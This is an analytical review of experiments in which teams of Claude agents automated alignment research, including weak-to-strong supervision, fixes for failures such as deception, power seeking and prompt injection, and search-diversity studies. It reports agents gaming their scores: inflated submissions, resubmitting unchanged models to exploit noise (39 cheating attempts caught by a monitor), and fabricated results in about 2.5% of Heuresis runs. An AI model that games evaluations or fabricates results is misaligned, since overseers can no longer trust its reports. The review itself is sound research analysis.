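The researchers also compared agents that chose their own steps with agents that followed the fixed workflow, which had led them to skip quick tests of their ideas. Anthropic writes that the fixed workflow hurt progress badly. Wen and colleagues argue that this happened because different ideas need different processes. One idea may depend on an assumption that a small experiment could test in minutes, while another may need only a full run. Agents without a fixed workflow decided which to do, so they could drop a bad idea early and save compute for the next one.

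Wen and colleagues' third choice was to let the language model pick the next idea to try, rather than use an evolutionary search. An evolutionary search keeps a set of ideas, selects some by score, and alters them to produce new ones. It can protect variety by rule, for example by giving extra weight to directions that score badly but have had few attempts. Their main objection is that a search based only on scores can drop a good idea because of a training fault that an agent could have fixed. They also expect a model's decisions to improve as models get better at planning and analysis, whereas a fixed search rule will not improve.

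This is more an argument than a measured result. A search rule also has the advantage that it can guarantee neglected families some attempts, whereas agents that decide for themselves may neglect some families, as the undirected team showed. Preferring model-led search therefore makes assigned directions more necessary. A rule could divide the compute between families while agents decided what to do within each, although Wen and colleagues don't report trying this.

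Wen and colleagues also tested a third way for agents to find one another's results, besides keyword search and local copies of every finding. It was a more flexible search tool that let an agent explore the remote database over several steps, but the agents kept typing short, keyword-like queries into it. Local copies still worked best. Wen and colleagues compare this to the advantage of reading widely over searching for a known paper.

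Better access could also make agents converge faster, since every agent sees every success. In the directed team, any such effect was evidently too weak to undo the spread. The researchers don't report how each way of sharing affected the entropy of an undirected team, which would show whether easy access to findings makes agents converge when they have no assigned directions.

### Overlap density and other methods

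Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, not including the one that reached 0.97. All five beat the human baseline by a wide margin, and the top three also beat the undirected team's final score.

| Method | PGR | What happens to the weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | 0.93 | Labels count for more if they agree with a true-or-false signal in the student's internal activations |
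| EM posterior | 0.78 | Probabilities that combine the teacher's label with the untrained student's own preference replace them |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Only the half that best fits the student's internal representation remains |
| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | The student trains on the teacher's most confident half first, then on everything |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Labels from which the student learns little move closer to "don't know" |

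The researchers single out overlap density as an "alien" idea, one that humans might not have considered. Before any training, the method runs every training example through the strong model and records the model's embedding of it. It then gives each example four scores.

- **Predictability.** A simple classifier learns to predict the teacher's label from the embedding, using only the other parts of the dataset. An example scores well if the classifier gives its label a high probability.
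- **Smoothness.** This is the share of the nearest examples in embedding space that have the same label. If nine of the ten nearest neighbours agree, the score is 0.9.
- **Density.** An example scores higher if its neighbours are close, because it then resembles many others in the data.
- **Moderate confidence.** An example scores highest if the teacher was about 89% sure of its label, and lower if the teacher was either more or less sure.

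The method expresses each score in standard deviations from its average (z), so that the four are comparable, and adds them with adjustable weights:

score = z(predictability) + w₂ · z(smoothness) + w₃ · z(density) + w₄ · z(confidence)

With all weights equal to one, an example scores 1.5 if it is one standard deviation above average on both predictability and smoothness, average on density, and half a standard deviation below average on confidence. The method keeps the top-scoring half of the examples, balanced between the two labels, and trains the strong model on them, leaving the teacher's labels unchanged.

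The rationale is that a label is probably wrong if it conflicts with the labels of all the examples that the strong model represents as similar. This works only for scattered mistakes. If the teacher always preferred the longer answer, for example, its errors would follow a pattern that the strong model can represent, so they could easily pass the predictability and smoothness tests.

The confidence score may be meant to catch some of these. It measures the entropy H of the teacher's prediction and subtracts a penalty proportional to (H − ½ ln 2)², which is zero at about 89% confidence. The penalty for a label with 99% confidence is about four fifths of the penalty for one with 60% confidence. The agent reasoned that very high confidence can be a sign of a shortcut and very low confidence a sign of noise. One of the human baselines did the opposite and trained on the teacher's most confident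 labels, as does the first phase of the MDL curriculum. Both agent methods worked, so the data don't show which treatment of confident labels is right, and a team that had settled on either view early would have missed the other method.

None of the techniques is unusual, and the researchers found the agents' methods much quicker to understand and check than they would have been to invent. They were more concerned that agents might raise the score by combining many tricks, which would make a method hard to reproduce and likely to work on only one dataset. They tracked complexity using a rating by Claude, the length of the code and the length of its pseudocode summary. All three rose with PGR early in the search, then levelled off while PGR kept rising. The agents regularly removed components one at a time to see which ones mattered, so they had already discarded most of the useless ones.

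### Transfer to other data and a larger model

The researchers next moved two of the methods to the maths and code data, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline for code. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but, according to Anthropic, made performance worse on code. It relied on judgements the strong model made before training, which were much poorer for code than for maths.

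The maths result also helps to check the original score of 0.97. Agents had repeatedly submitted to the same chat test data, so luck probably raised the top score somewhat (the winner's curse). The method scored 0.94 on maths data that played no part in choosing it, which suggests that most of the gain was real. Tuning the settings on that data may have inflated the 0.94 slightly. The comparison between the two teams rests on chat scores alone, so it doesn't show whether methods from a more varied search transfer better.

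A test on a production model was less successful. Wen and colleagues applied the EM posterior method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training infrastructure and data on which chat answers people find helpful. The method prompts the untrained strong model to judge which of two answers is better, using several phrasings and both answer orders. It uses these judgments and the teacher's confidence to estimate how often the teacher errs on each kind of example. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each label is right, and the student trains on these probabilities. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

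Accounts differ on which method this test used. Anthropic's summary says it was the agents' most effective one, and The Decoder's news report, *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, repeats this. Wen and colleagues' technical account names the EM posterior, which had scored 0.78 on the small models. If the technical account is right, nobody has reported how the method that scored 0.97 performs at production scale, and the failure is weaker evidence about the agents' best work than the news coverage implied.

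Wen and colleagues trace the failure to the strong model's initial preferences, which were too weak on this data to correct the teacher's labels. They asked the model only for a one-token choice between A and B, and think that letting it reason first might have produced a stronger signal. The failure on code was similar, in that both times the method relied on an existing ability of the strong model that turned out to be missing or hard to elicit. Methods from different families can share such a dependence, so a team that wants a backup for its best method would have to check what each candidate relies on.

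Agents also sometimes raised their scores without having a better idea. The researchers had not predicted any of the ways agents did this, but they detected and disqualified the entries. Limiting the number of submissions suppressed the behaviour only when the limit was extreme, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of search. When a team of agents shares a forum, one agent's inflated score can lead others to drop sound methods and build on the method that appears to be winning.

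A test set from a different source is not enough to catch methods that exploit patterns in the data, because some of these methods also did well on such tests in maths and code. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend that agents search on several datasets and domains at once, and that people then test the best-performing ideas on entirely new ones.

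## The experiments on ten alignment failures

The evidence for assigning directions comes from one problem, with one team per condition. Chen and colleagues ran a much broader test, with ten alignment failures and, for some comparisons, seven to thirty runs per condition. Their agents also converged on a few methods, but starting them from different ideas didn't raise their scores. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Chen and colleagues' agents soon abandoned the different ideas they started from.

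Chen and colleagues first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They have since dropped "reliably" from the title and limited it to "well-characterized" failures. They now claim only that the methods "largely" preserve the models' other abilities.

### The search and its score

A separate team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. Each team tried to fix a target model, which was a small open model with two to seven billion parameters. Besides sycophancy and jailbreaks, the failures included deception, hallucination, power seeking and prompt injection, in which a model obeys an instruction hidden in a document it is reading. Researchers had already studied all ten failures widely.

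The ten teams proposed 1,601 methods. Every team followed the same cycle of surveying the literature, writing a short proposal, running the training and recording the result on a shared leaderboard. The scaffold locked each proposal before training began, so an agent couldn't rewrite its reasons to fit the result. Agents also weren't allowed to train the target model on answers written by themselves or by any other stronger model. Without that rule, the easiest fix would have been to write good answers for the target to imitate, and the experiment would have revealed little about the agents' ideas.

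Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each one, the score is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method covers, which Chen and colleagues call headroom closed:

headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

For example, the untrained target scored 0.577 on one of the hallucination benchmarks, which is 0.423 short of a perfect score. A method that raised this to 0.70 would close 0.123 / 0.423, or 29%, of the headroom. PGR in the weak-to-strong experiment instead divides by the distance to the score of a model trained on correct labels, so the two percentages are not on the same scale.

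The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. For k benchmarks, that is the k-th root of their product:

overall score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ)^(1/k)

A method that closes 60%, 60% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks gets an overall score of 26%, the geometric mean, although the ordinary average is 42%. If any benchmark stays at or below its baseline, the overall score is zero. This rewards methods that change the behaviour itself and not just the answers to one test. In separate runs with only one scored benchmark, the gains mostly failed to carry over to others. However, a method that fixes the behaviour on two benchmarks and leaves the third unchanged also scores zero, so an agent that looks only at the overall score could easily discard a useful idea.

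Methods also had to pass tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. The evaluator disqualified a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. Each test had a few hundred questions, so a drop of about ten points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for the reported method on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, so general capabilities were largely but not fully preserved.

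The gains extended beyond the benchmarks that the agents could optimise. On all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a held-out test. Chen and colleagues then took whichever leading method did best on that test and tried it on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, where it still helped. They also used an auditing tool called Petri, in which one model converses with the target to try to provoke the failure, and the method reduced the behaviour in almost every case.

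A separate monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score from noise, deliberately exploiting the winner's curse. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

### Convergence on published methods

Most methods used one of three kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the target to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation trains it on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Self-distillation trains it to reproduce its own outputs from a situation where it behaves well. On seven of the ten failures, a single kind accounted for at least 88% of the methods.

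| Failure | Methods | Best score | Most common training | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | Preference optimisation | 100% |
| Deception | 162 | 82% | Supervised fine-tuning | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 149 | 79% | Supervised fine-tuning | 94% |
| Jailbreaks | 150 | 67% | Supervised fine-tuning | 59% |
| Social bias | 169 | 60% | Preference optimisation | 61% |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | Supervised fine-tuning | 96% |
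| Power seeking | 125 | 41% | Preference optimisation | 95% |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | Supervised fine-tuning | 88% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 177 | 39% | Supervised fine-tuning | 51% |
| Sycophancy | 216 | 26% | Self-distillation | 98% |

Chen and colleagues attribute this to the literature on each failure. For sycophancy, 98% of methods trained the target on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a published technique. Most of the agents added activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations in a chosen direction while it writes. They steered a copy of the target away from sycophancy, which gave the target cleaner answers to learn from.

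The agents could still change course. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, they switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation about halfway through, once it performed better. Some agent first had to try the less popular method, and the others could then see its results on the leaderboard and follow.

How narrow the search looks depends on how the methods are categorised. Chen and colleagues calculated entropy over the method families in each failure's literature, not over kinds of training. By that measure, the teams on privacy, hallucination and reward hacking kept exploring to the end, although each used almost only one kind of training. There are many ways to build the examples for supervised fine-tuning, and two methods that share a training procedure may rest on quite different ideas. The reward-hacking result is weak evidence, however, because that team proposed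 only 44 methods and each entropy value covers up to 41 of them, so the values could hardly have shown late convergence.

Searches confined to the wrong family of methods can perform much worse. Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy search three times with limits on what the agents could try. With supervised fine-tuning on public datasets, the best method closed 6.0% of the headroom. When agents could also construct their own examples, the best closed 4.5%, even though this team proposed more methods than any other. Also allowing a penalty that keeps the target's output probabilities close to those of a frozen copy of itself raised the result to 18.7%. The copy can be given a version of the question without the user's pressure, so matching it teaches the target to ignore the pressure. With no limits, the best method closed 26.4%.

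These are single runs, so the difference between 4.5% and 6.0% means little. The jump to 18.7% is much larger, and 84% of the valid methods in that run used the new ingredient. More attempts within plain fine-tuning evidently couldn't make up for the missing kind of training. This supports exploring until someone finds the right family of methods, but not staying spread out afterwards. On sycophancy, the unrestricted agents used the literature to find a good family from the start.

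Within a family, the agents kept adding components. In every search, an LLM judge rated later methods as more complex. Complex methods scored higher overall, but mainly because they came later. Among methods from the same stage of a search, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed, so the extra components may have contributed little.

### Starting from human ideas

To find out whether the agents needed better starting points, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 alignment researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. They gave each idea to a new team of agents and ran 30 comparison teams on the same failures without a researcher's idea. The agents given an idea first had to implement it faithfully. They could then improve it, combine it with others, or drop it if, after a fair trial, a different mechanism clearly worked better.

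The two groups reached similar scores, evidently in part because the agents recovered from poor starting ideas. On reward hacking and social bias, all nine human ideas scored zero when implemented as written, yet the seeded teams still did as well overall. The shared literature also reduced the difference between the groups, because every team had a survey of published methods and could find much of what a human expert would suggest.

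The human and agent ideas were sometimes close. For deception, the best human proposal and the agents' best method both trained the target to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a plain question. The human proposal concentrated training on prompts where the target had given in. The agents' method used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The target had to affirm the true statement and correct the false one, so it couldn't succeed by contradicting everything it was told.

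The five agents in each of these teams shared one idea, so the comparison tests whether the source of the idea matters, not whether variety helps. Chen and colleagues tested variety separately, on jailbreaks. They ran seven teams with no human idea, seven whose agents all shared one human idea, and seven whose agents each had a different one. They drew the five ideas for each team in the last group at random from the seven that humans had proposed.

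Different seeds made the search more varied at first. The entropy of method families, measured over eleven neighbouring methods at a time, started at 1.9 bits with five seeds and 1.5 bits with one shared seed, equivalent to about 3.7 and 2.8 equally used families. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, or roughly four per agent. In the second half of the search, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits. For comparison, entropy is 0.44 bits when ten of the eleven methods belong to one family and one to another.

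The diverse teams scored no higher than the others, and the teams without human ideas had the highest average score, but the differences were well within the uncertainty. Seven teams per condition is enough to detect a large benefit but not a small one. For example, if scores within each condition had a standard deviation of ten points, the difference between two conditions' averages would have a standard error of 5.3 points, and a true benefit of five points could easily go undetected.

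A more basic limitation is that the teams were diverse for only about an eighth of the search. The experiment therefore shows that a varied start didn't help on jailbreaks, but not what would have happened if the agents had kept working on different approaches, because no team did.

Chen and colleagues also report that breadth of exploration did not correlate with performance across the ten failures. The three teams that kept exploring finished at 40%, 57% and 96%, while the others finished between 26% and 82%. But each team worked on a different failure with its own benchmarks, and a team can score high on an easy failure however its agents search. Comparing several teams on the same failure, as in the jailbreak test, is much more informative.

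### Requiring unusual ideas

Another way to push agents beyond obvious ideas is to reject obvious proposals, as Chen and colleagues did for sycophancy and power seeking. Before an agent could train a method, an LLM judge with web search rated how surprising the proposal was from 1 to 100. Standard published methods score below 20, obvious combinations of known techniques score 21 to 40, and sensible but less obvious adaptations score 41 to 60. The judge approved only proposals above 60, which most researchers would not think to try. Agents could resubmit as often as they liked.

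| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise rating of the winning method, without filter | 39 | 42 |
| Surprise rating of the winning method, with filter | 64 | 66 |
| Headroom closed, without filter | 23% | 41% |
| Headroom closed, with filter | 34% | 41% |
| Petri audit, with filter compared to without | Worse | Much safer |

The higher ratings mostly result from the rule, since no method below the threshold could compete. Agents could also meet the requirement without losing performance on the benchmarks, which is more informative. They evidently had workable ideas that they wouldn't normally have chosen, so the default ranking of candidates is a likely place for ideas to get lost.

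The audits showed that benchmark scores alone would not have identified the better method for sycophancy or power seeking. On sycophancy, the unusual method scored better on the benchmarks but did worse in the audit, where Petri tested it in conversation and found it only slightly safer than the untrained model. On power seeking, the benchmarks showed no difference between two methods that behaved very differently in the audit.

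Each failure had only one filtered run, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The filter also doesn't guarantee variety within a team, because it compares each proposal with published work and not with the other agents' proposals. All five agents could propose the same unusual method and still pass.

### Removing the forum or the literature

If agents converge because they see each other's results, isolating them might help. Chen and colleagues tried this on sycophancy by removing both the forum and the leaderboard. They also removed web access, with and without a literature survey prepared in advance. They compared the best result after 150 methods.

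| Forum | Web access | Literature survey | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 17.1% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 29.4% |
| Yes | No | No | 20.7% |

The forum appeared to add about six points and the survey nearly nine, while the team without web access beat the team with everything by six. These differences are most likely due to chance, since repeats of a single condition varied by more, and it is hard to see why losing a tool would help so much. If the forum's gain was real, the forum did more good by spreading working methods than harm by making the agents alike.

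The same caution applies to the novelty filter's apparent gain of eleven points on sycophancy. It also came from comparing one run with another, and the differences above show how much two such runs can differ by chance.

Even with many repeats, this test would not separate the effect of seeing a ranking from that of sharing code, because removing the forum removes both. Testing a team that could read code without seeing scores would help to show which matters. Isolating the agents may not produce much variety either, since they are copies of one model and start from the same survey.

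### The comparison with 28 researchers

The human ideas also served as a baseline. The researchers had on average two and a half years of experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and followed the same rules as the agents. They could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the idea, but the concept had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and trained the target with it three times.

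The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. It scored 67% against 10% on jailbreaks, and 26% against 12% on sycophancy. A team of five agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 10.9 hours). At about $4 per agent-hour for the model, that cost $128, not counting the GPUs. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

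The researchers had to choose the method, data and settings in advance without seeing any results, while the agents could observe a failure, correct it and try again, so the comparison does not directly test who has better ideas. This was a severe handicap for the researchers because a method scores zero if it leaves any benchmark unimproved. On social bias, all four human ideas scored zero, but the agents also had no valid method scoring above zero for the first 6.7 hours, and they succeeded later because they could keep trying.

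The agents also had far more attempts. Their result on each failure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, whereas the researchers supplied one to seven ideas, so some of the agents' lead is luck in the scoring. The held-out tests show that the agents' methods worked, but not how much of their lead over the human ideas would remain in a new comparison.

In its own summary of the study, Anthropic reports 85% for the agents on deception and 20% for the researchers. The agents' figure averages the best method from each of several searches, while the researchers' figure averages six individual ideas, including the worst. According to the same summary, the agents' best method on deception did only 20% better than the best human idea.

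A fairer test of idea quality would compare the researchers' proposals with the agents' first proposals, before either had seen any results. The agents might not win that comparison, because on most failures they needed several hours of feedback to pass the best human idea. A fair comparison of whole research processes would give the humans the same opportunity to run experiments and revise their methods. Chen and colleagues propose a division of labour in which humans choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and humans refine what the agents find.

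### Did progress depend on variety?

Seeding teams with different ideas didn't help, but Chen and colleagues still think exploration matters. On average, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a search. They conclude that searches make most of their progress in the exploratory phase, before they converge.

The timing alone can't support this. A curve of the best score so far never falls, and it flattens as records become harder to beat, whether or not the search changes. Suppose a team draws 160 methods at random from the same normal distribution, with an average improvement of zero. The expected best is 2.16 standard deviations above average for the first 40 methods and about 2.67 for all 160. Without any change in variety, the first quarter of the methods would therefore provide 81% of the final improvement.

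Average variety also barely changed. Evenness, which is entropy divided by its maximum, stayed near 0.5 throughout (about 1.5 bits for eight families) and drifted down only slightly. The average combines teams that settled on one mechanism partway through with teams that never did, so the teams did not all stop exploring at the same time. Linking variety to progress would require checking whether each team's improvement slowed when it converged, or making some teams converge early and comparing them with the rest.

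Longer searches also levelled off. Chen and colleagues had twelve agents spend seven days reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a model with 72 billion parameters. The best valid method appeared 80 hours before the end, and none of the next 112 submissions beat it. The agents did find methods with higher safety scores, but all of these made the model refuse harmless requests more often and were disqualified under the rules. A lack of variety therefore need not be why progress stopped. More varied ideas would have helped only if some of them had raised safety without increasing these refusals.

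### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies found that agents without assigned directions tend to converge. Wen and colleagues saw a large gain on weak-to-strong supervision from giving agents different starting points, but Chen and colleagues saw no gain from this on jailbreaks.

| | Weak-to-strong supervision | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Nine agents, Claude Opus 4.6 | Five agents, Claude Opus 4.8 |
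| Starting points | Short, vague directions | Detailed methods from researchers |
| Variety during the search | Persisted | Fell to about 0.4 bits |
| Published methods | Best tuned baseline had a PGR of 0.23 | Large literature, surveyed in advance |
| Teams per condition | One | Seven |
| Effect on the score | 0.97 against just under 0.69 | No benefit |

The simplest explanation is that only one of the experiments produced lasting variety. An agent with a vague direction can replace a failed method and keep its direction, but an agent that starts from one detailed method can't do this as easily. If that method fails or a teammate's scores higher, the obvious next step is to adopt the teammate's, and the instructions for the work on jailbreaks explicitly allowed this. If so, the two results are compatible, because lasting variety may help even if brief variety doesn't.

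The strength of the literature probably matters as well. In Kitcher's model, a group should put everyone on the most promising method if it is far enough ahead of the alternative. For a well-studied failure, a survey may identify such a method before the search begins, in which case sending agents elsewhere does more harm than good. The sycophancy experiments fit this explanation, since nearly all the unrestricted agents used the kind of training that the restricted teams turned out to need. On weak-to-strong supervision, however, carefully tuned versions of known methods still left most of the gap open, so agents had more to gain from looking beyond them.

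The effect of difficulty is harder to judge. Assigned directions mattered most near the top of the weak-to-strong scale. On jailbreaks, all teams may have reached the limit of what half an hour of training can do for a small model. If so, even lasting variety would have made no difference. The jailbreak teams left about a third of the headroom open in the main experiment, but nobody knows how much of it any method could close under those conditions.

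Finally, the weak-to-strong result may be partly due to chance, because that comparison used two teams. The jailbreak comparison used 21, so its finding of no benefit is more reliable, but it tested a weaker intervention.

Of these explanations, the difference in lasting variety has the most direct support, because both studies measured it. The others are plausible but untested. Two experiments would help decide between them. The first would repeat the jailbreak test with vague directions and require each agent to stay within its own direction for most of the search. If entropy stayed high and scores still didn't improve, the strength of the literature or a limit on the target model would become the more likely explanation. The second would repeat the weak-to-strong comparison with several teams per condition.

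## Tests of prompts and search procedures in machine learning research

In the jailbreak experiment, different starting ideas kept a team's ideas varied for only about 20 methods. Lasting variety requires measures that continue to have an effect during the search. Machine learning researchers have tried making the model's sampling more random, asking it for several answers at once, showing it its earlier ideas, keeping an archive of the best idea of each kind, and explicitly managing the whole pool of ideas. In some of these studies, agents implemented the ideas and a test scored the results. In others, people or language models judged only the written ideas, which is weaker evidence because an idea that reads well may fail when someone implements it.

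### Narrowing the search on MLE-bench

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that variety helps, drawn from real runs. The runs used MLE-bench, a set of 75 tasks from the machine learning competition website Kaggle. An agent gets 24 hours to build a model for a task, such as detecting toxic comments, and earns a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human entrants. The study covers 11,000 attempts by six language models in different scaffolds, which took 264,000 GPU-hours.

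These agents draft up to five solutions, then repeatedly debug and improve them. Audran-Reiss and colleagues recorded which type of model each draft planned to train and computed the entropy of those types.

The scaffold clearly affected the variety of models in the first drafts. With OpenAI's o3 as the language model in both scaffolds, the two most common types of model made up 70% of first drafts in AIDE, while the four most common made up 68% in AIRA-greedy.

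Across all the agents, those with higher entropy tended to win more medals. The agents with the three stronger language models also tried more types of model per task, averaging 3.5 compared with 2.8 for the rest. This correlation can't show that variety caused the success, because a stronger language model may both suggest more approaches and write better code.

Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with one language model, DeepSeek-R1, on 22 of the tasks, with ten runs per task in each of two scaffolds. The normal prompts encouraged variety by showing the agent its earlier drafts, asking for a different approach each time, and asking for a simple solution first and more complex ones later. The low-diversity prompts left out the last two instructions and told the agent to make each new draft similar to the earlier ones. This raised the share of tasks on which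 an agent tried at most two types of model from 40% to 70%.

| | Greedy search | Monte Carlo tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Change in medal rate | −6.9 points | −8.4 points |
| Valid submissions, normal prompts | 98% | 98% |
| Valid submissions, low-diversity prompts | 92% | 90% |

About half of the lost medals came from two competitions, both about converting written text to its spoken form. The low-diversity agents kept trying to use the language model T5, failed to get it working, and ran out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other approaches to fall back on.

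Much of the benefit of variety therefore came from protection against failed implementations, and this shrinks as agents get better at coding. If an agent has a 60% chance of getting any given approach to work, trying three independent approaches raises its chance of a working solution to 94%. If the chance per approach is 95%, the two extra approaches add only five points. Newer models now outperform all those in this study, so the effect on current agents could be much smaller. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect variety to matter in future mainly for exploring possible solutions, but they could not separate that benefit from the protection against failed implementations.

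The experiment also compares normal agents with agents whose search was deliberately narrowed. Narrowing the search did harm, but the experiment doesn't show that widening it beyond the normal prompts would help.

The instructions determined how agents used their memory. Both groups saw their earlier drafts, but one moved away from them and the other stayed close. A shared forum is also a list of earlier attempts, so asking agents to propose something different from every entry would make their proposals more varied.

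### Sampling temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. A higher temperature T makes the distribution more even. Each token's probability is proportional to p^(1/T), where p is its probability at T = 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% at T = 1, their probabilities become 91%, 7% and 2% at T = 0.5, and 59%, 25% and 16% at T = 1.5.

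Raising the temperature, the easiest way to get more varied output, did little to help research agents. Audran-Reiss and colleagues took the greedy agent, removed all three encouragements to variety, and ran it at temperatures above and below the recommended 0.6. The medal rate and the share of valid submissions didn't change. Of five measures of performance, only a rating based on head-to-head comparisons improved.

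They suspect that the temperature also affected how well the agent wrote code, which could have hidden a benefit from better ideas. A scaffold can avoid this problem by raising the temperature only when generating ideas, as the automated research system *InternAgent* (2025) does.

Temperature may also be too weak to undo what training has done. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the problem to the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, and found that raters still tended to judge the more typical answer as more helpful. They model the reward that a chatbot learns from as

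reward = true usefulness + α · log p(answer)

where p is the probability that the model gave the answer before this training, and α measures the raters' preference for typical text. They estimate α at about 0.6. Among equally useful answers, training then changes each probability from p to something proportional to p^γ, with

γ = 1 + α/β

Here β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier version. The effect is like lowering the temperature, but it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens. If γ is 3, the probabilities of three answers change from 50%, 30% and 20% to 78%, 17% and 5%.

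An agent often can't tell which research ideas are better before testing them. It may well then choose the most familiar one, and every copy of the model will favour the same idea. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on a related remedy, points out that this loss of diversity can come from the training data and the learned weights as well as from how the model samples.

### Asking for several answers at once

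Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, changes the prompt to request five answers, each with its probability, instead of one. A stricter version accepts only answers to which the model gives a probability below 10%. They reason that a model asked for one joke is most likely to give the most typical one, but a plausible reply to a request for a distribution of jokes has to contain several.

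On creative writing, verbalized sampling raised diversity, measured by embedding distance, to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of direct requests. In a test on poems, the model scored 45% for diversity before any chat training. After preference training, it scored 11% with direct requests and about 30% with verbalized sampling, so it could still produce much of the variety missing from its responses to direct requests.

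It is less clear that the probabilities matter. Zhang and colleagues also asked people to rate how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One answer per request | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

A plain list achieved nearly all of the gain from verbalized sampling for jokes, but almost none of it for stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers in one list. An agent's scaffold should therefore ask for several candidates in one request, whether or not it also asks for probabilities.

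None of these tasks involved research ideas. The closest to a research outcome was an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 maths questions and then trained smaller models on them. Average accuracy on three maths benchmarks was 32.8% without this training, 30.6% with questions from separate requests, 34.3% with questions from lists and 36.1% with questions from verbalized sampling. The questions from separate requests were the least varied, and training on them lowered accuracy. Many of the agents' methods for fixing alignment failures also depended on constructed training examples, and more varied examples might improve those methods without any change to the ideas behind them.

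### Keeping the best idea of each kind

A prompt affects one request at a time, so to preserve variety over a long search, a team can also change which ideas it keeps. Quality-diversity search aims for a collection of solutions that are good and different from one another (*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2025). The best-known version, MAP-Elites, divides the possible solutions into cells and keeps the best one found in each (*Monte Carlo Elites*, 2021).

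Suppose a team sorts its methods into cells by kind of training and complexity. A simple preference-optimisation method that closes 40% of the headroom would replace one in the same cell that closes 35%, even if a method in another cell already closes 67%. A greedy search would drop the 40% method, but here new ideas can build on the method kept in any cell. The choice of cells matters, because ideas in different cells are never compared even if they are nearly identical, and two quite different ideas in one cell can't both be kept. Another version, novelty search with local competition, has no fixed cells and lets the archive grow as new kinds of solution appear.

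*IDEAgent* (2026) applies quality-diversity search to written research ideas. Several agents revise each idea repeatedly, using feedback on different aspects of its quality to fix faults. To keep ideas distinct, the system compares each new one with finished ideas, their earlier versions and rejected proposals. Keeping a record of rejected proposals should stop agents from working on the same bad idea twice, but it could also block a good idea that the system rejected by mistake.

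IDEAgent's measure of success is Yield, the size of the largest set of ideas that all pass a quality threshold and differ enough from one another. If six of ten ideas pass but four of those are near-copies of one another, Yield is at most three. Unlike the average distance between ideas, Yield doesn't rise when a system adds nonsense. Across 32 computer science topics, IDEAgent's Yield was 3.89 times that of the best competing system.

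That ratio is less impressive than it looks, because a modest number of acceptable ideas produces a large ratio when the competing system scores zero on almost every topic. IDEAgent also produced at least one acceptable idea on eight times as many topics, so the competing system did so on at most four of the 32. Yield measures the quality of the written idea, including its rigour and clarity, and not the results of trying it.

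Archives look less promising in real runs. *Heuresis* (2026) compared six search strategies, including a greedy one, MAP-Elites and an evolutionary one, over 3,222 scored runs. Archives and similar strategies could steer the search towards better, more varied or more novel ideas, but they didn't find ideas that were both more novel and better. No idea was rated "Original". Few ideas had only minor similarity to earlier work, and just one of those scored in the top ten.

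*Heuresis* tested three areas, including unlearning, which is close to alignment work and involves making a model forget particular knowledge. The result there and elsewhere contrasts with that of Chen and colleagues' novelty filter, under which unusual methods scored at least as well as ordinary ones. But the filter had only one run per failure, so the much larger set of runs in *Heuresis* is better evidence of what archives achieve. Agents in *Heuresis* also fabricated results in at least 40 of 1,628 runs (about 2.5%). An archive could keep a fabricated result for a long time if no honest result in the same cell scored higher.

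### How AIM chooses the next idea

An archive's cells must be defined in advance, whereas *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) has a language model sort the ideas afresh in every round. AIM, short for Agentic Idea Manager, borrows its structure from Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings when each trial takes substantial resources. In Bayesian optimisation, a statistical model called the surrogate predicts each untried option's score and how uncertain that prediction is. An acquisition rule then picks the next trial, favouring options with a high predicted score or a very uncertain one.

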